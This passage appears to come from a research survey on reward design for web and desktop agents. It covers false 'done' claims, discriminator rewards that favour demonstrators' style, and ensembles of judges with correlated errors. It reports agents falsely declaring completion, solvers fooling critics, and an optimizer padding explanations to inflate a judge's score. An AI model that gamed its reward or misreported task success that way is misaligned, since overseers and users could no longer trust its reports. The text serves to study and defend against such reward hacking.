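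Other parts of the training also favored short episodes. For the initial demonstrations, Yang and colleagues kept the shortest successful trajectory for each task. They then limited episodes in the first 90 rounds to 15 steps and gave no reward to any that ran out of steps. This gives the agent a reason to call "done" on an unfinished task just before the limit, because a lenient judge might accept it. However, they did not divide each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, as an earlier version of GRPO for long trajectories does. That division favors short runs, since a turn in a three-turn success counts five times as much as a turn in a fifteen-turn success. They left it out to avoid weakening the signal from harder tasks.

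The average number of steps can also fall without any run getting shorter. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent's success rate was 47% before reinforcement learning and 65% after training with only the 15-step limit. If successes always took 8 steps and failures 20, which are invented lengths, that increase alone would lower the average from 14.4 to 12.2. Separate averages for successes and failures would show how much of the fall came from the higher success rate.

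Several measurements would help distinguish efficiency from quitting:

| Measurement | If the agent became more efficient | If it learned to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on tasks completed both before and after training | Fall | Stay about the same |
| Success by task length | Rises on long tasks too | Stalls or falls on long tasks |
| Requirements unmet at the final step | Become rarer | Become more common |
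| Continuing from the same page after "done" | Rarely changes the outcome | Often completes the task |

Yang and colleagues provide partial evidence for the second row. When they lowered the training limit from 15 steps to 10, success fell from 65.0% to 60.7% on Online-Mind2Web and from 63.3% to 57.3% on DeepShop, the two benchmarks with longer tasks, but rose slightly on WebVoyager. The tighter limit may have taught the agent to stop too soon, or may have kept it from practicing the later parts of long tasks. Model judges measured success in all these tests, so people or checkers would need to verify the unmet requirements.

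The most direct test is to continue runs after the agent stops. Researchers could ignore the agent's first "done", keep the browser open, and have one fixed agent take over runs from both early and late in training. If the fixed agent completed a larger share of the tasks abandoned late in training, that would suggest the trained agent had learned to quit. The comparison should exclude tasks blocked by login walls or other obstacles that continuing could not overcome.

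Stopping early can also save tokens while lowering success. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can judge if a task is still feasible, defines a "false abort" as stopping a run that would have succeeded. Ending runs whenever the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens and had the highest rate of false aborts, 6.6%.

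### Premature completion without reward training

Agents often declare success too soon even when researchers haven't trained them on a judge's verdicts. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, tested this with VLAA-GUI, a system that uses existing models to operate a desktop. Without an explicit completion check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 falsely declared completion on 105 of 361 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps. These cases made up 95.5% of its failures.

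The check has two parts. First, the agent turns the instruction into a few conditions that should be visible on the screen and compares them with the evidence at every step. Then, when it proposes to stop, a separate call to the same model reviews the original instruction, the current screen and the recent history. If this judge rejects the claim, the agent receives an explanation and continues. In one case, the agent had to make a presentation's slide numbers red. The judge rejected its first attempt to stop because the numbers were still gray and its second because the file wasn't saved. The agent then saved the file, and the judge accepted the result.

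OSWorld's checking scripts supplied the evidence of true success. The results varied with the model and the number of steps allowed:

| Model and step limit | False completions without / with the check | Success without / with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 105 / 91 | 68.8% / 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 98 / 86 | 68.5% / 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 102 / 100 | 67.3% / 68.8% |
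| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 97 / 72 | 66.0% / 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 steps | 63 / 28 | about 54% / 43.2% |

With a limit of 15 steps, the check removed more than half of Gemini's false completions, but its success rate fell by about 11 points. Preventing an agent from stopping doesn't help if it has too few steps left to finish, and checking uses up some of them. On 60 of the OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 100 steps, adding the check raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3. But on Windows tasks with a limit of 50 steps, Gemini succeeded 60.4% of the time with the check and 51.3% without it.

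Even with the check, 91.9% of Sonnet's failures at 100 steps ended in a false completion. Using the same model as agent and judge may contribute, since both can misread the same screen, and some requirements aren't visible on the screen. Besides early stopping, these counts include agents that changed the wrong setting by mistake and then declared the task complete, and probably some valid solutions that the scripts rejected.

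*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) uses a narrower measure of early stopping on long command-line tasks. Of 124 runs that agents ended themselves, 14 failed the hidden final check even though the agent still had time left and had done most of the work, earning at least 0.75 on a graded progress score.

Neither study trained the agents, so these errors are a baseline. Only an increase above such a baseline during training could be attributed to the reward.

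### Teaching an agent when to stop

An agent can also fail to stop when it should. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, a 35-billion-parameter agent sometimes placed the correct order on a replica of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, did not detect that the order was complete, and placed another. The researchers trained it with two signals from a prompted Claude model. A reward discouraged actions after the order was complete, and an imitation term trained the agent to call "done", as Claude recommended.

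They then tested the agent on screens from new runs where the order was already complete:

| Training | Share of screens on which the agent called "done" |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reward only | 0% |
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Both | 97% |

The reward alone couldn't teach the agent to stop because it never tried "done" on these screens, so there was nothing to reinforce. Imitation taught the agent, which had been carrying on too long, to call "done". But with only eight training examples, it also began to do so on some unfinished tasks. The cause was overgeneralized imitation, and there was no sign that the agent had learned to exploit the judge. The scores in the table don't measure this side effect because stopping was correct on every screen tested.

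The researchers report that the problem went away when Claude had to confirm completion before the agent could stop. The evidence that Claude is reliable in this role is thin, since it consists of three correct judgments on a small test. According to the replica's database, the trained and untrained agents each succeeded in two of five complete attempts at the Fiverr task. The untrained agent placed no extra orders in those attempts. It failed when it didn't finish the checkout, which learning to call "done" couldn't fix.

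A completion check can also be too strict. In one test, four models judged whether the tasks shown on 16 screens were complete. None accepted any of the 14 unfinished tasks, but GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model each recognized only one of the two completed orders, and a smaller Qwen model recognized neither. Two completed orders are too few to estimate an error rate, but a judge that missed a completed order in real use would send the agent back to the task, and the agent might order again.

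## Drift toward the style of the demonstrations

A discriminator's score can teach an agent to stop early. It can also reward the agent for copying the experts' phrasing, formatting or clicking habits, because it measures how closely the agent resembles them.

### The adversarial objective

Adversarial imitation alternates between training the discriminator and training the agent. For each trajectory τ, the discriminator outputs *D*(τ), an estimate of the probability that the expert produced it. The two kinds of update push the same quantity in opposite directions:

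$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{expert}}[\log D(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\log(1 - D(\tau))]$$

The discriminator increases the objective by giving high probabilities to the expert's trajectories and low probabilities to the agent's. The agent, with policy π, decreases the objective by producing trajectories that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

Suppose both sources supply equal numbers of trajectories and the discriminator becomes as accurate as possible. Its output is then $p_E(\tau)/(p_E(\tau) + p_\pi(\tau))$, where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are the probabilities that the expert and the agent produce τ. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which in this ideal case becomes

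$$r(\tau) = \log \frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_\pi(\tau)}$$

This formula has no term for task success, which affects the reward only because experts succeed more often than the agent does. A perfect copy of the expert would succeed as often as the expert. But an agent in training is far from a perfect copy, and some of the expert's behavior is much easier to copy than the rest.

### When a habit outweighs a completed order

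In the notebook example, suppose the expert shoppers restate the user's conditions before paying in 95% of the demonstrations, while the agent does so in 5% of its attempts. A confirmation page appears in 98% of the demonstrations and 50% of the agent's attempts. A discriminator could then identify the source of a trajectory more accurately from the restatement alone (95% of the time) than from the confirmation page alone (74%).

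If the two features are independent within each source, the ideal discriminator gives these rewards:

| Restates the conditions | Order confirmed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +3.62 |
| Yes | No | −0.27 |
| No | Yes | −2.27 |
| No | No | −6.16 |

A failed order that shows the expert's habit receives a higher reward than a completed order that doesn't. If a GRPO group contained only these two kinds of attempt, the update would make the failure more likely and the success less likely.

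The agent can start restating conditions immediately but needs practice to complete a checkout, so restating will probably spread first. Once it is as common in the agent's attempts as in the demonstrations, a retrained discriminator can no longer use it to tell the two apart, and completion counts for more. But any of the many other habits in a web trajectory could become the next shortcut, such as the wording of search queries, the order in which a shopper opens reviews, or the layout of the closing message.

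The same formula penalizes a valid but unusual route. Suppose the user has bought these notebooks before, and the agent reorders them from the order history. If the experts did this in 1% of the demonstrations and the agent does it in 30% of its attempts, the route changes the reward by log(1/30), or about −3.4, while the confirmation page adds only 0.67.

Web and phone agents face a similar problem when developers reward them for matching single recorded actions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study such a reward in *GUI-Libra*. It uses rules instead of a discriminator to compare an action's type, text and position with the demonstration. A match is good evidence that the action was valid, but a mismatch is ambiguous because several actions may advance the task and the recording contains only one.

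They derive a lower bound on the success rate:

$$\text{success} \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

Here *H* is the maximum number of steps, *M* is the average probability that the agent chooses the demonstrated action, and η is the probability that it chooses a different valid action. *C* measures how far the agent strays from the situations in the demonstrations. For example, when *H* = 10 and *C* = 1, two agents with *M* = 0.9 get the same score against the demonstrations. If four-fifths of one agent's other actions are valid, the bound guarantees it 80% success. If the second agent's other actions are all wrong, the bound guarantees it nothing.

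*GUI-Libra* reduces the penalty for mismatches when few of the agent's sampled actions match the demonstration, since many of the others may be valid. This can help but is sensitive to its settings. The method also uses a KL penalty to keep the agent near its imitation-trained starting point. According to the paper's analysis, this makes matching scores a better guide to real success. But the KL penalty works partly by keeping the agent on demonstrated actions, so it does not reward the agent for finding a better route.

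### Comparing two answers to the same question

*Escaping the Verifier* uses one language model as both solver and critic. The solver reasons and writes an answer. The critic, which serves as the discriminator, receives this answer alongside the expert's answer to the same question, reasons about both, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The paper calls the critic "relativistic" because it compares two answers instead of classifying one alone.

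In the mathematics experiments, the critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie gives a higher expected reward whenever the critic's chance of being right is below 55%. The solver gets 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie, so it can still get a steady reward once the two answers are equally good.

The method did better than imitation alone on all three kinds of task and came close to training with a checker on the number puzzles:

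| Task and model size | Imitation alone | Relativistic critic | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown number puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | No checker exists |

The mathematics results provide little evidence about style. The researchers discarded DeepMath's worked solutions and used only the correct final answers as the expert's answers. The critic compared the solver's result with a reference, which left few stylistic habits to copy. Poems offer many more, but GPT-5 judged them, so a higher score could reflect better writing or just features that GPT-5 happens to favor.

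Training was unstable without several safeguards. With a critic that classified single answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 36.9% on DeepMath, compared with 41.3% for the full method. When the researchers stopped retraining the critic on old answers, the solver cycled through a set of tricks that fooled the critic. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually declared ties by default. On poetry, the solver's and critic's rewards both oscillated even with the full method, although the evaluation score rose overall.

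Training a web agent with this method would require an expert attempt at every training task. The developers would also have to decide what the critic receives. Whole trajectories would again show it the wording and clicking habits. Final answers alone would hide the clicks but wouldn't show whether the shop had accepted the order.

### Sorting solutions by their answers

Fanconi and colleagues warn that a discriminator trained to separate an expert's solutions from a model's tends to learn style. They therefore use the expert's solutions, and any of the model's that reach the same final answer, as good examples. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and corrupted copies of the expert's, such as copies with a changed number or a flipped arithmetic sign. Both groups contain the expert's style and the model's, so style alone no longer separates them.

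An experiment on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model tested each change:

| Training data for the discriminator | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Expert's solutions against the model's | 31% |
| Sorted by final answer | 56% |
| Sorted, with corrupted expert solutions added | 56–58% |

As the researchers added these changes, the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 and then to 0.54. With the full set of corruptions, the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. This is the most direct measurement of a learned reward shifting from formatting to correctness, but it covers only one small model on short mathematics problems.

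Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from sorting by answer. This step compares answers with the demonstrations, so it acts as a task checker if the demonstrations are correct. The paper describes its method as free of an external verifier because the comparison uses the demonstrations, but its algorithm describes the step as sorting by "answer correctness". Fanconi and colleagues also used accuracy on validation problems to choose which version of each model to keep. An order on a live website has no short answer to compare, so sorting by answer, the most effective part of the method, isn't available there.

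The results also depend on how often the discriminator scores the text. With one score at the end of each solution, the trained model beat plain imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The three gains on school mathematics were 14 to 16 points, and the other four were under 2. When the discriminator scored every token, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics was 38.4%, compared with 85.8% for a single score and 70.1% for plain imitation.

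In some runs, especially those with frequent scores, the agent overoptimized the learned reward, which rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. The discriminator's own accuracy can't show this, because it should approach 50% whether the agent becomes as good as the expert or only learns to look like one.

### Wording that earns reward on its own

Rewards that don't come from a discriminator can also favor style. *Reward under attack* (Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), as reported by Gupta and Joshi, examined process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. After a model was trained against one with GRPO, rephrasing its responses removed 43% of its gain in reward. If training had raised the average reward from 0.40 to 0.80, for instance, rephrasing would have lowered it to about 0.63.

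A reward that tracked only the logic should barely change when the wording changes. But the remaining 57% isn't necessarily real improvement, because rephrased text can keep other superficial features, such as its length or the number of steps. Rephrasing can also introduce mistakes. Rephrasing the untrained model's responses too would show how much of the loss comes from rephrasing itself.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar effect in a contract-review system. An automatic optimizer repeatedly rewrote the reviewing agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer added an instruction to open every explanation with a set passage full of terms the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%,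 but the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

The same type of judge had also rejected an explanation for lacking a standard phrase, even though it identified the same invalid clause as the human reviewer. Some explanations that passed after the rewrite may therefore have been sound before it and failed only because of their wording. If so, the higher score still didn't reflect a better agent.

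This is one practitioner's account of changing prompts, and the optimizer never updated the agent's weights. The samples were also small, with at most 19 cases in each of Wahi's compliance tests. With so few cases, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% is only possible with 5, 10 or 15 cases. If both figures come from one test, they cover different numbers of cases.

### Ways to make style count for less

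*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* (2026) trains a verifier to score a trusted demonstration's action above the agent's alternatives after the same earlier steps. The agent then trains on the verifier's scores. Because the earlier steps are identical, the verifier can't use how the expert reached the page or phrased earlier reasoning to distinguish the expert's action from the agent's.

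The two actions can still differ in style, and the demonstration may not be the only correct choice. If the expert searched for notebooks and the agent opened the order history, the comparison would mark a valid action as worse. The method scores a trajectory by its weakest step, or by a smoothed version of that score, so a failed step is harder to hide among polished ones. With step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the average is about 0.73 but the minimum is 0.2. The same rule could also give a successful attempt a low score because of one unfamiliar but valid click.

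The paper reports the best precision so far on *AgentRewardBench* and competitive results for its 7-billion-parameter agent on ScreenSpot and Mind2Web. ScreenSpot tests whether a model can locate items on a screen, and Mind2Web compares an agent's actions with recorded ones. Neither benchmark would show whether the agent had learned to copy the demonstrators' habits but not to complete more tasks.

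A reward written as code is easier to inspect. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads demonstrations and failed attempts and writes a Python function that scores them. The model repeatedly revises the function using examples that the function scored badly, and the search keeps the versions that do best on the adversarial objective. For the notebook order, a person could read the function, delete a line that rewards restating the conditions, and keep one that checks for a quantity of two on the confirmation page.

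In BabyAI, a grid world in which agents follow simple instructions, an agent trained with a single code-based reward function for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 31% for a standard adversarial method and 95% for training on the true reward. The code-based method used 8 demonstrations per task, and the adversarial method used 2,000. But the code could read the grid's contents directly, while the adversarial method's discriminator worked from images, which may explain part of the difference. Because BabyAI episodes end on success, both methods used only the final state of each demonstration as a good example, which removed most of the habits in the demonstrations that could have distorted the reward.

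The phone experiment is closer to web use, but its failures were too easy to tell from its successes. The good examples came from tasks in the Clock app, such as setting a timer, and the bad ones came from other apps, so a function that only checked whether the Clock app was open could have separated them. Unfinished attempts within the Clock app would have made a better test. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code handles complex inputs such as pixels poorly, so the approach suits pages whose structure a program can read.

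Developers can also use demonstrations only to start training the agent, as in *OpenWebRL*. Once that agent began training on a judge's verdicts, it received no reward for resembling the demonstrations. An agent can still pick up their style through imitation before reinforcement learning begins. The demonstrations in *GUI-Libra* contain an average of 210 tokens of reasoning per step, and ordinary imitation weights every token equally, so most of the training can go into reproducing the wording of the reasoning. *GUI-Libra* weights tokens that describe the action twice as heavily as reasoning tokens, and tokens that give the action's screen position four times as heavily.

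A small set of demonstrations limits how much text the agent copies, but a few examples can be enough to pass on a bad habit, as the cheating in *Countdown-Code* showed. Researchers could find out which works better by comparing the success of agents that start from small and large sets. They would also have to count how often each agent repeats the demonstrators' habits to tell whether style explains the difference.

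### The missing experiment on web agents

Researchers have not yet shown a web agent becoming more like its demonstrators while its true success rate stops improving. The closest evidence comes from work on mathematics, a contract reviewer's prompts, and rewards that compare one action at a time.

Researchers could test for drift directly by training an agent on replica websites, with a discriminator providing the reward and a hidden checker measuring success. Before training, they would list habits that distinguish the experts, such as restating conditions or opening reviews. They would then track how often each habit appears in successful and failed attempts separately, since a habit common in successful attempts could become more frequent simply because the agent succeeds more often. If the habit also became more common in failed attempts while the overall success rate stayed flat, that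 would be evidence of drift.

The researchers could also test the reward on edited trajectories. They could reword the agent's reasoning without changing its actions, or replace the experts' usual route with another that leads to the same order. Neither change should affect the score much. A third test, based on Fanconi and colleagues' corrupted solutions, could keep the wording and clicks of an expert's recording but end it with a declined payment. A reward that still scored this recording highly would be measuring the expert's style more than the result.

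## Ensembles and repeated judging

If one judge is easy to fool, developers can combine the verdicts of several judges or ask the same judge several times. Either method helps only if the verdicts are not all wrong on the same runs. Three judges that each accept 20% of failed runs will all accept the same failed run 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if their errors coincide.

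Real judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose each judge still accepts 20% of failed runs, but 15% of failed runs fool every judge, and the judges err independently on the rest. Just over 15% of failed runs then pass all three judges, and adding more judges can't bring that figure below 15%.

### Ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores *R*₁ to *R*ₖ that *k* reward models give to the same output:

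$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The last formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement, scaled by λ. With yes-or-no verdicts, the mean is the share of judges that accept, and the minimum is 1 only if every judge accepts. A majority rule gives a reward of 1 when more than half of the judges accept.

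The notebook order shows how much the choice can matter. Take three copies of the invented judge, each accepting 95% of successes and 20% of failures, with independent errors. The agent's honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. It can also make a false claim that one judge accepts 90% of the time and the other two accept 20% of the time, or a different false claim that each judge accepts 90% of the time. The average rewards are:

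| Rule | Honest attempt | Claim that fools one judge | Claim that fools all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Majority | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Mean minus variance (λ = 1) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Unanimity | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.73 |

Under the mean and the majority rule, fooling one of the three judges still earns a higher reward than an honest attempt, but the honest attempt earns more under the disagreement penalty or unanimity. None of the rules protects against a claim that fools all three judges. Under unanimity, such a claim earns 0.55 more than an honest attempt, the same advantage it would have with a single judge.

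### Reward models for chat and summaries

Researchers first tested these rules on models that write a single reply. Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. Coste's team trained five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against them. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human raters often disagree.

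When the language model wrote up to 12,500 replies and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest, the gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher with the noisy labels. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization in these tests, but using the mean score did not when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 training steps, the two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

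This design can't reveal every shared error. If the gold model favored long answers and all five reward models learned that preference from it, the gold score would count the preference as correct.

Running several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three small scoring layers on one shared network and used the lowest score. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this performed about as well as three separate reward models. The result suggests that separate models fine-tuned from the same starting point may add little diversity.

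Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that possibility in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also changed the sample of text each model read. They fine-tuned every model five times on each task, mostly on human preference data. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

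All the reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more once a language model had been optimized against one of them. For summaries chosen by the largest reward models, a bigger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the unoptimized model at these rates:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
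| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it could share the ensemble's errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate prompted model as the evaluator, they found more overoptimization in reinforcement learning.

They also found habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In one experiment, about half of the trained assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. In another experiment, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful.

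The lists are informative because the preference data gave no apparent reason to favor them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on outputs far from their training data. Their scores then agree, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't lower the reward for those outputs.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Using modern prompted judges from different companies might seem to guarantee more diversity than changing the seed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language problems. In two of the sets, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The study treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct.

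To measure how much independent information *k* judges provide, Kohli used their average error correlation ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide:

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

On the main set, the correlation ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of problems, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the majority vote.

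Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous problems on which people also disagree. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern in judges choosing the better of two responses. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI averaged 92% accuracy, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as different versions of Google's Gemini did.

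Errors by frontier judges and smaller open-weight judges were much less correlated, at 0.07. A panel of eleven that mixed the two types was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. Independent errors don't compensate for weak judgment if there are enough weak judges to sway the vote.

### Judges of agent trajectories

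The closest comparable evidence on agents comes from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues), which reports a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71 for the top judges' verdicts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

That figure alone is weak evidence of shared errors, because accurate judges agree whenever both are right. Two judges with 90% accuracy and independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.64 if they accepted half of the runs. A kappa of 0.71 would imply that both were wrong on about 2.8% of runs instead of the 1% expected from independent errors.

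A three-judge vote gained only one point, whereas three independent judges with 90% accuracy would reach 97%. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that the judges tended to fail on the same difficult trajectories.

They also calculated that an oracle that picks a correct verdict whenever any judge in the pool gives one would be 99% accurate. This doesn't show that better voting would help much, because an oracle can score well just because some judges are lenient and others strict. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of successes and GPT-5.2 rejected 92.2% of failures, so an oracle choosing between these two would be right at least 95% of the time. A real voting system would have to choose which judge to trust without access to the correct answer.

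Results from *CUARewardBench* allow a comparison between adding a second judge and querying the same judge again. The first three rows below use the strict prompt, and the last adds a vote from GLM-4.5V with a more lenient prompt. *J* and the precision for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time both follow from the two acceptance rates.

| Rule for accepting a run | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | *J* | Precision at 20% success |
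|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V accepts | 77.0% | 16.5% | 0.60 | 54% |
| GLM-4.5V accepts twice | 65.5% | 12.8% | 0.53 | 56% |
| GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B both accept | 59.0% | 6.8% | 0.52 | 68% |
| Majority, with the lenient GLM-4.5V vote added | 86.3% | 20.3% | 0.66 | 52% |

GLM-4.5V accepted 12.8% of failures on both of two queries, compared with about 2.7% if its errors had been independent from one query to the next, so most of its wrong acceptances were consistent mistakes. Its errors also overlapped with Qwen's, but much less. The share of failures that both models accepted was 6.8%, compared with about 3% if their errors had been independent.

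The different model was therefore a better second opinion than querying the same model again. But requiring both judges to accept discarded many real successes and lowered *J*. The gain in precision may justify that loss for imitation, but the majority rule would be better for GRPO with purely random errors. Under the majority rule, however, one strict judge can't block a false success that the other two votes accept.

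The benchmark paper proposes abstaining unless all three votes agree. Under this rule, 89.8% of accepted runs were real successes, and 93.3% of rejected runs were real failures. The counts imply that the panel abstained on about a third of the runs. In training, the agent isn't penalized for a disputed attempt as it would be for a rejected one, but a group of five attempts may contain only two or three that GRPO can compare. If the judges mostly disagree about difficult tasks, the agent will learn less from those tasks. The paper raises this concern but doesn't test the method in reinforcement learning.

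### Unanimous voting in training

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) used repeated judgments to train an agent that operates desktop software. They gave the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the instruction and every screenshot. They queried it four times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and rewarded the agent only when the judge accepted the attempt all four times.

Suppose the judge accepts a failed run half the time. The probability that it accepts the run four times in a row is only 6%. For a real success that it accepts 90% of the time, the probability is 66%. But a failed run that the judge always accepts still earns the full reward, because repeated queries measure the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy.

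The researchers trained separate agents with different judging procedures and tested them on OSWorld tasks involving Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, and the video player VLC. OSWorld's scripts measured true success. The researchers calculated precision and success recall from manually labeled trajectories on other tasks.

| Judging procedure | Precision | Success recall | Agent's true success |
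|---|---|---|---|
| One query, including the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| One query, without the agent's text | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Four unanimous queries, without the agent's text | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Requiring a unanimous verdict across four queries raised precision by 7.8 points and true success by 1.6. The gain in true success is small, since success rates on the full benchmark varied by about a point between test runs. Removing the agent's text improved true success by the same amount without extra queries. Removing the text also addresses a different problem, because a misleading closing message would appear in all four queries.

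Given its precision and recall, voting raised *J* only if more than a third of the labeled trajectories were real successes. The agent's low success rate on OSWorld suggests that the share may have been smaller. If so, *J* fell while the agent improved, which fits the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

The main results also suggest that voting did not remove every error. Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 30 are impossible, and the correct response is to say so. After the full training procedure, the agent's success rate rose from 11.3% to 15.8% on the feasible tasks but only from 17.7% to 20.2% overall. These rates imply that the agent correctly handled about 27 of the 30 impossible tasks before training and about 21 after.

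Yang, Su and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The judge may know too little about particular programs to recognize an impossible task, and false positives may have made the agent overconfident. Asking the same judge four times would not give it that knowledge. The averages don't show whether the agent falsely claimed success on these tasks or kept trying until it ran out of steps.

Another system that uses repeated judging is described in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo. Its developers train a phone agent on hundreds of real devices and take a majority vote over several queries to one judge. The result isn't a simple success verdict. The judge counts the subgoals a task requires, *N*, and the number the agent reached, *D*. With *T* as the number of steps taken, the reward is

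$$R = 0.5\,\frac{D}{N} + 0.5\,\frac{N}{T}$$

The second term is meant to discourage detours. Taken literally, it gives a reward of at least 2 to an agent that quits after one step of a four-subgoal task, and 0.9 to one that reaches all four subgoals in five steps. The developers may cap the ratio, and they also reward individual steps. But a vote couldn't correct this problem, because the judge's counts would be accurate. Since the reward combines all these parts with voting, the agent's overall results don't show how much the voting helped.

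The same developers use a stricter method for testing. Several judges with different rules must all accept a run, and human experts decide when the judges disagree. This directs the experts to uncertain cases, but they never see a false success that every judge accepts.

### Which errors an agent could still exploit

The methods remove different kinds of error:

| Method | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves |
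|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries to one judge | Verdicts that change from one query to the next | The judge's consistent mistakes |
| Reward models with different seeds | Accidents of a single training run | Habits learned from common data or pretraining |
| Judges based on different models | Mistakes particular to one model | Mistakes the models share, and anything missing from the record |

The table assumes a cautious rule for combining the judges' verdicts, such as unanimity. With the mean or a majority vote, an agent may still gain reward from an error that only some of the judges make.

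Researchers have trained models against an ensemble long enough to expose shared errors clearly only in work on chat and summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their models roughly to convergence, and the lists and long summaries appeared during those runs. The voting results for agents in *OSReward* and *CUARewardBench* come from judging finished trajectories. Gupta and Joshi found no reinforcement learning tests of two methods designed to combine correlated judges.

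*ZeroGUI* is an exception for repeated queries, but its training was short. The agent made one pass through the generated tasks and then one through the test tasks. If its training attempts had the same 15-step limit as its tests, the first pass had at most about 42 updates. The models in *AdvJudge-Zero* took up to about 170 training steps to settle on empty answers, but *ZeroGUI* used far more data per update, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. *ZeroGUI* also kept a KL penalty and didn't report precision on the agent's later trajectories.

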